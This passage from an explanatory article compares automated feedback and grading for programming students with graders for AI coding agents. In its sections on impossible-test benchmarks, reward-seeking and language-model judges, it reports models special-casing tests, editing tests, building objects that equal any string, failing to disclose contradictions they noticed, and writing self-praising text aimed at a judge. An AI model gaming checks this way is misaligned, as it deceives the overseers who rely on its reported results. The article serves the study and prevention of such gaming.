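    return result
```

The student had asked for help on the course forum, where someone replied that the function should return [0] for a constant. The student then started `result` as [0] instead of an empty list, which put an extra zero at the front of all the other answers. Nobody answered the student's next question.

Suppose the teacher's list has three corrections: a return statement may return [0] instead, a loop may start one place later, and a comparison may become false. The program has two return statements, one loop and two comparisons. Each of these five places can be changed or left as it is, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible programs.

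The tool turns each optional change into a switch, and a solver sets the switches. The solver could begin with the input [5] and change the first return statement to return [0]. A checker then looks for an input on which the new program and the reference solution still differ. It might find [2, −3, 1, 4], for which the program returns [0, −3, 2, 12]. Starting the loop at 1 removes the extra zero.

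The next difference could come from the input [1, 0, 3], which stands for 1 + 3*x*² and has the derivative [0, 6]. The original program got this right by accident, because it added a zero for the constant and skipped the zero that belonged in the answer. With the loop corrected, it returns only [6]. So the solver also changes the comparison with zero to false, and the program no longer skips anything.

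The checker now finds no difference, and the solver looks for a solution with fewer than three changes. There isn't one, so the tool reports these three. With the longer list of corrections that Singh and colleagues used, the tool searched more than 10 million possible programs in about 40 seconds.

For each change, the tool can report the line, the faulty expression, the part to replace and the replacement. The teacher decides how much of this the student sees, from the line number alone to the replacement, which gives away the answer.

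The checker covers only small inputs, in this case lists of up to four small numbers. This is still more than 65,000 inputs, compared with the course's ten tests, but it does not prove that the programs match on every input.

Singh and colleagues tried the tool on 13 sets of student programs, mostly from introductory courses at MIT. After they removed programs with syntax errors, about 40% of the total, the tool found a repair for 65% of the incorrect ones. The rate ranged from 31% to 85% across the sets and was lowest for an exercise on evaluating polynomials. Almost half of the incorrect programs for that exercise used a function that finds the first position of a value in a list, which gives the wrong position for the second of two equal coefficients. None of the small corrections available to the tool could fix that. Other programs it could not repair were empty or did nothing relevant.

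### Borrowing from correct programs

A large course may already have thousands of correct programs that show how to fix an incorrect one. *Automated Clustering and Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments* (Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger, 2016) describes Clara, a tool that uses these programs instead of a teacher's list.

Clara first groups the correct programs. It puts two programs in the same group if their loops are arranged the same way and their variables take the same values in the same order on a set of test inputs. The code within a group can still differ, and in one group for the derivative assignment, students used 15 ways to write the step that adds a term.

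When a student submits an incorrect program, Clara compares it with each group of correct programs that has the same loops. It matches their variables, replaces expressions that give the wrong values with expressions from the correct programs, and chooses the repair that changes the least. About half of the repairs combined code from at least two students.

Clara repaired 97% of 4,293 incorrect programs from an online MIT course, in 3.2 seconds on average. The 97% isn't very informative, because Clara can always replace everything inside the student's loops with someone else's code, and 436 of the programs were empty. Gulwani and colleagues therefore inspected 100 repairs and judged 81 good. Another 11 were correct but didn't follow the student's idea, and for the other eight they couldn't tell what that idea was.

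The tool by Singh and colleagues repaired only 19% of the same programs, but the version tested was a faster one with fewer corrections on its list. When both tools found a repair, the repairs were about equally good. Clara's main advantage was that it could make larger changes, such as adding a variable. But it can't help the first students who attempt a new exercise, because there are no correct programs yet to base repairs on.

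### Feedback written by language models

A language model can comment on a program without a list of corrections or a collection of correct programs, but its comments may be wrong.

In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, Heickal and Lan (2026) studied 215 students in a Python course. When a program failed the instructor's tests, the student got a hint from GPT-4o mini, a failing test written by the same model, or no AI feedback. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated 92.5% of 442 sampled hints as helpful, 5.4% as vague and 2% as incorrect, and found none that revealed the solution. Heickal and Lan do not report checking these ratings by hand, so the true error rate could be higher.

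The failing tests were much less accurate. Only 66% were valid, in that the student's program failed them and the reference solution passed. Both programs failed another 24%, and the remaining 10% didn't expose any mistake. Running the tests on both programs before showing them to the student would have caught all the invalid ones. Written hints are harder to check this way.

Language models can write better hints when given evidence from other tools. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) cites research in which hints improved when the model received failing tests and a corrected program. It also cites a study in which hints for beginners contained some misleading information and too little detail near the end of an assignment.

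Models may also help too soon or too much. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), four models acted as teachers for a smaller "student" model solving debugging problems, mathematics problems and brain teasers. The teachers saw the student's reasoning a little at a time and could interrupt once. They did so in 90% of cases, usually early. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded without help.

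When the teachers instead saw the whole attempt and knew whether the answer was correct, they interrupted fewer than 3% of successful attempts. A grader that comments only on programs that fail its tests has similar information.

Teo and colleagues also compared the models with 50 people on 30 of the brain teasers. The models tended to give complete solutions, while people gave more limited hints. Heickal and Lan may have avoided this by telling their model to write a brief hint about one issue and not to suggest code changes.

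### Better resubmissions and later performance

The easiest effect to measure is whether students do better on the exercise they got feedback on. In the experiment by Frankford and colleagues, 212 students at two Austrian universities each did three Java exercises, with a different kind of feedback for each. Their final programs averaged 65% with hints from GPT-3.5, 58% with test results and 41% with only compiler messages. Yet the students rated the test results more useful than the hints. Some said the hints became confusing once their code was mostly correct.

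Students who do better with a hint may not have learned anything they can use on the next exercise. To find out, researchers have to test them without help. Frankford and colleagues cite a large randomised study by Ahmed and others of feedback on compiler errors, in which students given the feedback fixed errors faster in lab sessions but did no better in the exam.

*It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments with language models. In the first, students who received hints did better than the other group on the tasks with hints. On eight later tasks without hints, their first submissions were correct less often, but they solved the tasks faster. In the second, 69 learners aged 10 to 17 wrote better code while they could use an AI code generator. Tests without the generator, one immediately afterwards and one a week later, showed no significant difference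 in overall correctness.

*Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance* (2024) offers more favourable evidence. In its experiment, one group got GPT hints about compiler errors in the first set of tasks but not in the second. When the error was a missing closing parenthesis, this group did better than the control group in both sets, so the benefit lasted after the hints stopped, although this is a very simple mistake.

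Mihaylova and colleagues also studied their own web development course, using three successive models. In the first period, the odds that a student's next submission was correct were 29% higher after a hint about a single issue and 52% higher after a broader diagnosis than after ordinary grader feedback alone. The advantage was less consistent in later periods.

On the final project, students who had received AI feedback on exercises in the same part of the course solved 95.6% of the steps, compared with 98.1% for those who hadn't. This doesn't show that the feedback did harm, because students chose whether to turn it on and it appeared only after an incorrect submission. The students who used it had also needed more attempts on project steps they began before their first AI feedback, so they may have found the course harder.

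The odds of a correct next submission fell by about half for every 205 extra characters in the message. Difficult mistakes may need longer explanations, though, so shortening the messages wouldn't necessarily help.

Overall, the evidence that feedback helps students fix their current program is much stronger than the evidence that it helps them write the next one better when they get no feedback.

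### Feedback for a coding agent

A coding agent uses feedback to produce a better patch. It doesn't have to learn for the next task, so there is no reason to withhold the answer. The feedback can be a failing test or an unmet rubric criterion. For example, an agent whose Matplotlib patch gives an inset chart a size of zero could be told that the inset must keep its correct size and position, and then try again.

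Agents already do much of this themselves. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) analysed 7,745 records of agents at work and found that they ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task.

The kind of feedback matters for models too. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), seven models corrected their own short programs using error messages. They fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of those where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. An undefined-name message includes the name, which usually points to the cause, while a failed test may show only that the answer is wrong.

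Like a student, an agent that writes its own tests can build the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the code. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by having one agent write the test and another write the patch.

The testing agent receives the issue and the old code, but not the patch. Its test must fail on the old code, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. The repair agent then writes a patch, and the software runs the test on it. If the patch fails, the repair agent receives the output and can revise the patch up to five times, but it can't change the test. It may submit a failing patch if it judges the test to be wrong. The benchmark's official tests decide whether the final patch counts as resolving the issue.

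In one Django task, the program had to reject a value of the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if the value wasn't empty, so an empty list got through. The test used an empty list and failed. The agent then changed the condition to cover every value except `None`, and the new patch passed.

Here are the shares of tasks resolved, averaged over three runs:

| Repair agent and benchmark | No feedback | Test written by the same model | Official failing tests as feedback |
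|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-Bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2% | 57.3% | 69.4% |

Qwen did worse with feedback from tests it had written itself. Only 22% of those tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix, compared with 88% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When Qwen used GPT-5.6 Sol's tests instead, it resolved 65.3% of the tasks. A wrong test can lead an agent to change a correct patch, much as an invalid test can mislead a student.

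Tao and colleagues suggest that the gain on SWE-Bench Pro was small because its tasks usually have more requirements, while each generated test focuses on one. Another advantage of the official tests is that their output can reveal a required function name or error message that the issue doesn't mention. Some of the gain in the last column may therefore come from learning these details rather than from fixing the bug.

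The researchers also used feedback to train the Qwen model separately as a repair agent and as a testing agent. The trained repair agent resolved 68.3% of the tasks on its first attempt, without any feedback, and 72.6% with tests from the trained testing agent. The first figure is the closest equivalent to a student's score on a later exercise done without help.

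## Programs written to satisfy the grader

A student can raise a score without understanding the task. One way is to submit a lookup table of the test inputs and their answers. This is a clear case of gaming the grader, which means raising the score without satisfying the specification. Another way is to keep changing the program and resubmitting it until the score goes up. This may produce a correct program, but the student has relied on the grader instead of testing the program themselves.

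The usual remedies all have drawbacks. Hidden tests prevent students from copying the expected answers, but a student who fails one gets little help in finding the mistake. Fresh random inputs defeat a lookup table, but they require a reference solution and can miss rare faults. Limiting submissions encourages students to check their work first, but someone who misreads the output format can waste several attempts on a trivial error. Delayed feedback has the same purpose, but it slows down even students who tested carefully.

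### A penalty for making the program worse

*STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY* (Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues, 2021) describes a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia in which students worked in pairs and could request a grade only every 12 hours. Many still relied on the grader instead of their own tests. The researchers thought these students were "learning the grader, not learning the concepts".

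The course counted each pair's best score, so a bad submission couldn't lower it. An earlier rule that counted the last score hadn't helped, because students resubmitted their best version before the deadline.

In early 2020, the course introduced regression penalties. Whenever a pair's score fell, they permanently lost half the difference from their final grade. A drop from 89 to 87, for example, capped the pair's final grade at 99. The course forgave each pair's worst drop.

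Baniassad and colleagues compared the first large assignment, which had 42 tests, with the same assignment in the previous term:

| | Without penalties (163 pairs) | With penalties (137 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average submissions per pair | 8.96 | 4.62 |
| Submissions that lowered the score | 8.5% | 2% |
| Pairs whose score fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Average grade | 92% | 82% |

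Of the 241 students who answered a survey, 163 said they had been more cautious, and 83 said they had done more of their own testing. But 50 mentioned stress. Twelve pairs stopped trying to improve once they had 90–95%, although none of them had used their one free drop. Another pair waited so long to submit that they missed the deadline and failed the assignment.

The average grade fell by ten points, far more than the average penalty of 1.45 points. Baniassad and colleagues suspect that free resubmission had inflated the earlier grades, but they call this conjecture. The penalties could also have discouraged some weaker students from submitting improvements.

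The comparison has other problems. The course dropped the 12-hour wait and the marks for test coverage in the same term, and gave students a few basic tests to run themselves. The count for the earlier term also includes uploads that students made only to share code with their partners. The penalties may therefore not have caused some of the fall in submissions. Without coverage marks, many students didn't upload their tests, so the researchers couldn't check whether those tests had improved.

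### Tests that no honest program can pass

Gaming is hard to measure because a program can pass the tests either by solving the task or by exploiting the grader. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests so that they contradict the specification. For example, if the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers and a test requires it to reject 7, any function that passes must violate the specification.

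The researchers made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer. The "conflicting" version includes both the wrong test and the original, so a function would have to return two different results for the same input to pass both. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (349 tasks) and LiveCodeBench, which contains programming-contest problems (103 tasks). For SWE-bench, the researchers removed any altered task whose tests could be passed by the developers' patch or an empty patch.

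The models could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times on the contest problems. Their instructions told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Many models passed anyway. These are the shares of one-off SWE-bench tasks they passed:

| Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| o3 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
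| GPT-5 | 76% |

GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Within SWE-bench, the models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap between the two sets in any simple way.

Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks on the conflicting tasks, including special cases for the tested inputs and functions that counted how often a test had called them. In one Django task, a test required the same value to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 created a type of object that equals any string.

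GPT-5's rate on the conflicting contest problems fell from 92% with a loose instruction to 1% with the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered it only from 66% to 54%.

Whether all of this counts as cheating is debatable. Under the loosest instruction, models were told to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that passed the tests was still following half of the instruction. The 54% figure is better evidence of a problem, because in that case GPT-5 had been told to stop if it found a faulty test.

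Letting models end a task by flagging it for a person helped much more. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

### Newer models

Two studies from autumn 2026 used similar tasks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude models impossible contest problems from ImpossibleBench. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used 20 short Python tasks written for the study, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. One task asked for a palindrome checker that ignores punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

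| Model | Ghosh, one-off problems | Ozer and Nti |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 86% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Not tested | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 65% |

The two results for Sonnet 5.5 are hard to reconcile. The contradictions in Ozer and Nti's tasks may have been easier to recognise, and the instructions also differed. A model's rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tasks and instructions used to measure it. None of the models Ghosh tested passed a conflicting problem, which a single special case can't satisfy.

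A model's answers to questions about cheating can also fail to predict its behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut when Ozer and Nti described workplace dilemmas to it, but it had the highest cheating rate of the five models on their coding tasks. The three models that cheated on those tasks clearly disclosed the contradiction in only 27% of episodes, although they identified it in their reasoning in 95%.

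Models may admit to cheating more often when asked to report what they did. After Ghosh asked the model to tell the user what it had done, all 55 programs that cheated in Ghosh's main experiment came with an admission. Before that, Sonnet and Opus had never mentioned their special cases. But the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models did not consistently admit attempted cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time.

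### How training can strengthen the habit

Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training software makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored higher. Code that handles only the tested inputs gets the same reward as a correct program if it passes the tests.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. The equation's main term is the covariance between having a trait and being successful. If a share *p* of attempts has the trait, and attempts with and without it earn average rewards of *r*₁ and *r*₀, the covariance is

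*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀).

Suppose a model special-cases the tests in 1% of its attempts at some hard tasks. Those attempts always pass, while the others pass 10% of the time. The covariance between special-casing and passing is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.009. Once half the attempts contain special cases, it is 0.225, about 25 times as large. Special-casing therefore spreads slowly at first and then much faster. If no attempt contains a special case, the covariance is zero and special-casing can't spread.

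The reward doesn't have to depend on the trait directly. The researchers simulated a trait that tended to accompany good actions but did not affect the reward, and the equation closely matched its spread.

Training could also teach a model to work out what the grader rewards and produce it, which is a more general strategy than special-casing. Such a model is hard to tell apart from one that tries to do what its developers want, because both behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the right behavior.

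Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a model that reads them in its instructions may suspect a test.

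They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 and had not received the safety training that a released model would.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
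| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early model's rate by 16 percentage points and the late model's by 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more often on minor points of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Other parties' preferences had much less effect on how behaviour changed during training.

This is good evidence that one training run made o3 more sensitive to its grader, but it doesn't show that all reinforcement learning does so. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a test of the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Because this was one person's course project on a different model, it doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it does limit how far that result generalises.

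Differences in the training tasks might explain why the effect appears in some models and not others. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what a grader rewards can help on every task, while a trick for one set of tests helps only on those tests. If this argument is right, adding more kinds of task could make a model less dependent on any one trick and more inclined to do whatever graders reward.

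Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, offers a more general framework that breaks the change in how common a trait is into separate, measurable training pressures. Measuring them could help test arguments about why a trait spreads, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

### Rubric scores as rewards

Some tasks have no tests to supply a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) extends reinforcement learning to these tasks by using rubrics. A language model receives a question and a reference answer and writes a list of weighted criteria, labeling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). A judge can then score an answer against the list, and the score becomes the reward.

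Rubrics can also supplement rewards that software can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research that used checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either kind alone. Other researchers used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that still reached the right answer.

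Using a rubric score as a reward is riskier than using it as a measurement, because training reinforces the judge's mistakes. The Astropy patch that left part of the program unusable got a high rubric score, which would be a single wrong grade on a leaderboard but would make similar patches more likely if used in training.

Rubrics for code can include integrity criteria, but in a weighted average a model can make up points lost on integrity elsewhere. If the tests count for 10 points and integrity for 1, a program that passes by special-casing the tests earns 10 of the 11 points, while an honest program that fails them earns only 1. Giving no points to programs that fail on integrity would remove this incentive, as long as the judge noticed the special case.

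In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to question other models and discover hidden behaviours. They found that two different rewards could rise without the investigation improving. The first scored how concerning the findings were, and the model learned to manufacture alarming ones. The second depended on finding a behaviour that the researchers had planted, and the model learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

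A judge that compared two investigations of the same model gave a more robust reward. The researchers also had to include models with nothing to find, to keep the trained model from raising too many false alarms. This work did not involve code or itemised rubrics, but a coding judge could have similar trouble if a model learned to write convincing explanations for patches that don't work.

### Text that influences the judge

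A submission can contain text addressed to a language-model judge, such as a comment that the code is correct. The comment doesn't affect tests, but the judge reads it along with the code.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives a simple example of how training could encourage such text. A small model rated its own answers from 0 to 9, and the rating became its reward. In one of 60 runs, it learned to describe its answer as "complete and well-structured" and worth 10 out of 10. Because the model was its own judge, this toy experiment gives little evidence of how often such text would fool a separate judge.

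Explanations can also mislead a judge even when they aren't addressed to it. In one ImpossibleBench task, Django was supposed to prefer a new option name to an outdated one, but the altered test required the opposite. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and justified this as "backward compatibility". Claude Opus 4, as the judge, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

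Their judges detected 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. The explanations may account for some of this difference, but SWE-bench patches are also harder to check because they can involve many files. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 cheating programs and flagged 5 of 202 honest ones. Those programs were short and their special cases were obvious, so the result doesn't show that newer judges would do as well on large patches.

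One precaution is to remove comments and explanations before the judge assesses correctness, and show them only when it grades documentation. Running the code is safer still, because it gives the judge evidence that doesn't come from the submission's author.

### Classroom remedies for models

Hidden tests work on models, as on students, because nobody can copy an answer without seeing it. On ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on the original tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but did not stop them from writing special cases.

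Testing on new inputs also carries over from student assignments to AI-written code. A function that rejects 7 only to satisfy a faulty test will fail a sound test that includes 7, and one that hard-codes the answers for a few inputs will probably fail on others. However, extra tests may detect little gaming that a good judge would miss. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that held-out tests improved detection only minimally, while a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases.

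Limiting submissions has a smaller effect. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. A limit can't prevent gaming on the first attempt. In Ghosh's study, 16 of the 55 cheating programs already contained a special case before the model had run any tests.

Delaying grades makes even less sense for agents. A 12-hour wait for a grade gives a student time to think and a reason to test the program, but an agent can sit idle until the grade arrives and continue exactly where it stopped.

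Warnings seem to depend on fear of being caught, so a model with no course to fail might be expected to ignore them. Ghosh tested this by adding one sentence to Sonnet 5.5's instructions on the same 60 impossible problems:

| Added sentence | Problems on which Sonnet 5.5 cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
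| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

All four sentences reduced cheating without a measurable loss of honest passes, and the most effective one didn't mention being watched. In Ozer and Nti's study, a notice that a human auditor would review every file change had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. When told that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, the seven models cheated in none of 280 episodes. Warnings may therefore work partly by conveying what the user wants, and stating this directly is more reliable.

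Regression penalties depend more on sanctions. They changed students' behaviour because the students cared about their final grade and remembered the rule between submissions. An agent fixing a single bug has no final grade. A developer could subtract the penalty from the reward during training, but the model might then learn to stop while its program still had faults, as some of the student pairs did at 90–95%.

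Developers can also penalise models for gaming the grader during training. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may only change what a model believes its grader rewards in a particular setting. The model could then behave well wherever it expects that grader and continue to game others.

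## Where the comparison between students and AI developers fails

Students and AI developers both submit code to imperfect graders, which can reject correct work from either. A test that allows only one arrangement of duplicates in a binary search tree rejects correct student programs, and a test that imports a function not mentioned in the issue rejects correct patches. In both cases, someone has to check the specification to find out whether the test or the program is wrong.

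Students have some protection because they can complain. When an agent fails, people may assume it was at fault. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a suite of tasks in which coding agents revive old software. The researchers found 28 defects in their own graders, 24 of which rejected good work and two of which accepted bad work. They had first blamed the model in all but one case.

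### What the score is meant to show

When a teacher grades a function for finding the second-largest value, the mark is meant to show what the student knows, and the teacher usually doesn't need the function itself. A developer who accepts a patch from an AI agent needs the patch to work, regardless of whether the agent understood the bug, remembered the fix or guessed correctly.

A benchmark score is also used to predict how a model will do on other tasks. If those tasks are similar, the prediction doesn't depend on any claim about understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model that answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions correctly should get about 95% on another sample from the same source.

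The prediction is less reliable for different kinds of tasks. If a model resolves 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. This accounts only for chance in which tasks of that kind were included in the benchmark, not for the difference between the benchmark's public Python projects and a company's private code in another language.

A score can also measure something narrower than the task's subject suggests. One task in the software revival suite is about solving the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases, but its tests don't require a solver. The three strongest models wrote real solvers anyway, between 477 and 1,560 lines long. A pass therefore shows only that the program works through the specified interface, just as correct Fibonacci numbers don't show that a student can use recursion, because a loop produces them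 too.

### Tests designed for human misunderstandings

An exam contains only a few of the questions a teacher could ask. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that these are enough to test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways.

Suppose students misread "second-largest distinct value" in only two ways. Some count duplicates separately, and others think it means the second item in the list. Both groups would return 3 for [3, 3, 1], where the right answer is 1, so this one test identifies every student who misread the task. But a model's code might contain an error that no student makes, such as ignoring negative numbers. That code would pass this test and fail on [5, −1, −2].

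Mancoridis and colleagues state the argument formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every possible use of it as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any person who answers all of them correctly must have the interpretation *f*\*. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* elsewhere.

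Keystones are therefore valid tests for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do. If models make different mistakes, an exam written for people is no longer guaranteed to be valid, but it can still be a good test. It may happen to expose a mistake that only models make, as a test with negative numbers would in the example.

To measure how often the problem occurs, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, none of them from programming. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they got 40% of the tasks wrong, both when writing their own examples and when editing examples. They were wrong about whether an example was valid about 28% of the time, which is an error score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means random guessing.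 GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

In another experiment, models produced examples and non-examples of a concept and later judged their own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. These contradictions are hard to reconcile with the formal argument, which assigns each model a single interpretation of a concept. A student who thinks that haikus have a 5-8-5 pattern will make the same mistake in every haiku, but a model that contradicts itself may not have a stable interpretation to test.

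The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the experiment had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the first objection with a stricter test, which counted a concept as understood only if the model both defined it and judged several examples correctly. The models' later performance was only modestly better under this test. In response to the second objection, they describe mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but these can't show how often people would fail the same tasks. The post's author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The post also halves all the error rates to undo the paper's scaling, although the paper had doubled only those for judging examples.

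*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects more generally to treating an ability as something a model either has or lacks. The definition of potemkin understanding treats ability this way, since a single wrong use of a concept is enough to show that an interpretation isn't the correct one, *f*\*. Someone choosing a coding model would rather know how often it makes mistakes and on which tasks.

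The models in the experiment are now old, and o3-mini's consistency suggests that at least some of the problem was temporary. But *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), a study closer to programming, found related failures in newer models. The researchers planted faults in definitions of software terms. All the models missed 69 of the faulty definitions, most of which had structural faults such as a missing condition. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, accepted a definition that omitted the condition that pages of memory are loaded only when needed, and supplied the missing condition in its own reasoning. The researchers concede that people would also find some of these omissions hard to spot.

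### Student bugs and model bugs

The argument about exams depends on whether models and people make different mistakes. In *Synthetic Students*, MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to insert bugs into five Java programs and compared the bugs with 18 types of mistake from a study of 37 million attempts by students to compile code. When GPT-4 was given no further guidance, 68.8% of its bugs fell outside these types. Mismatched parentheses and brackets made up 33% of the students' mistakes but only 5% of GPT-4's.

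The 68.8% figure overstates the difference. Many of the bugs outside the list were off-by-one errors, such as starting a loop at 1 instead of 0, which are common among students. The second half of the same study used a collection of such errors made by 900 students. GPT-4 was also asked to invent the bugs, and these may not resemble the mistakes it makes when trying to write correct code.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had contest medallists compare 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by human contestants of similar strength in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark of programming contest problems. The model made 34 more errors than the humans in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer in implementing them. Only the humans made mistakes in setting initial values and formatting input or output. The model's programs also failed on the sample inputs printed in the problem 45 more times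 than the humans' programs, but o3-mini had no way to run its code before submitting it. Current agents can run theirs, so this difference has probably shrunk.

Other studies compare code quality. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive than human code, but had more unused elements, leftover debugging code and serious security weaknesses. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that three models often wrote functions that ignored some of their inputs. Both studies compared models with human developers in general rather than with students, and many of the faults they counted would not make a program give a wrong answer.

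There is also evidence that models and people make some of the same mistakes. Developers surveyed for *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) said that models' bugs were mostly unlike human ones, but that people also misread requirements and miss unusual cases. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) found that models sometimes mistook a task for a familiar one, such as checking for balanced brackets, and overlooked details in the description. Students who have practised a standard exercise too often can make the same mistakes.

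*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compares models' wrong answers with students' recorded answers to 3,202 multiple-choice questions in school and college subjects. When a model chose a wrong answer, it was the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would give 33%. The questions didn't involve programming, and none of the models had more than 72 billion parameters.

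Today's best models rarely make beginners' mistakes. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) tested models on 60 questions based on 30 known misconceptions about Python. One is that `and` always checks both conditions, when Python skips the second if the first is false. All six models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered all 60 correctly. A grader that looked only for these misconceptions would pass all six models, whatever other mistakes they make.

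The evidence suggests that people and models make many of the same kinds of mistake but in very different proportions. Teachers' tests concentrate on common student mistakes, so they may be poorly suited to catching a model's. Experiments with HumanEval+ support this, since tests that had caught other models' mistakes were better at exposing GPT-4's than tests chosen for catching planted faults.

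### Many attempts at one task

A student in an exam usually gets one attempt at each question. A developer can have a model try the same task hundreds of times, without the model remembering earlier attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced HumanEval, reports the results of such repeated attempts as pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests.

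One could estimate this by making *k* attempts at each task and recording whether any passed, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead made *n* attempts, usually 200, and counted the number *c* that passed. They then calculated the chance that a random selection of *k* of those attempts would include at least one that passed:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

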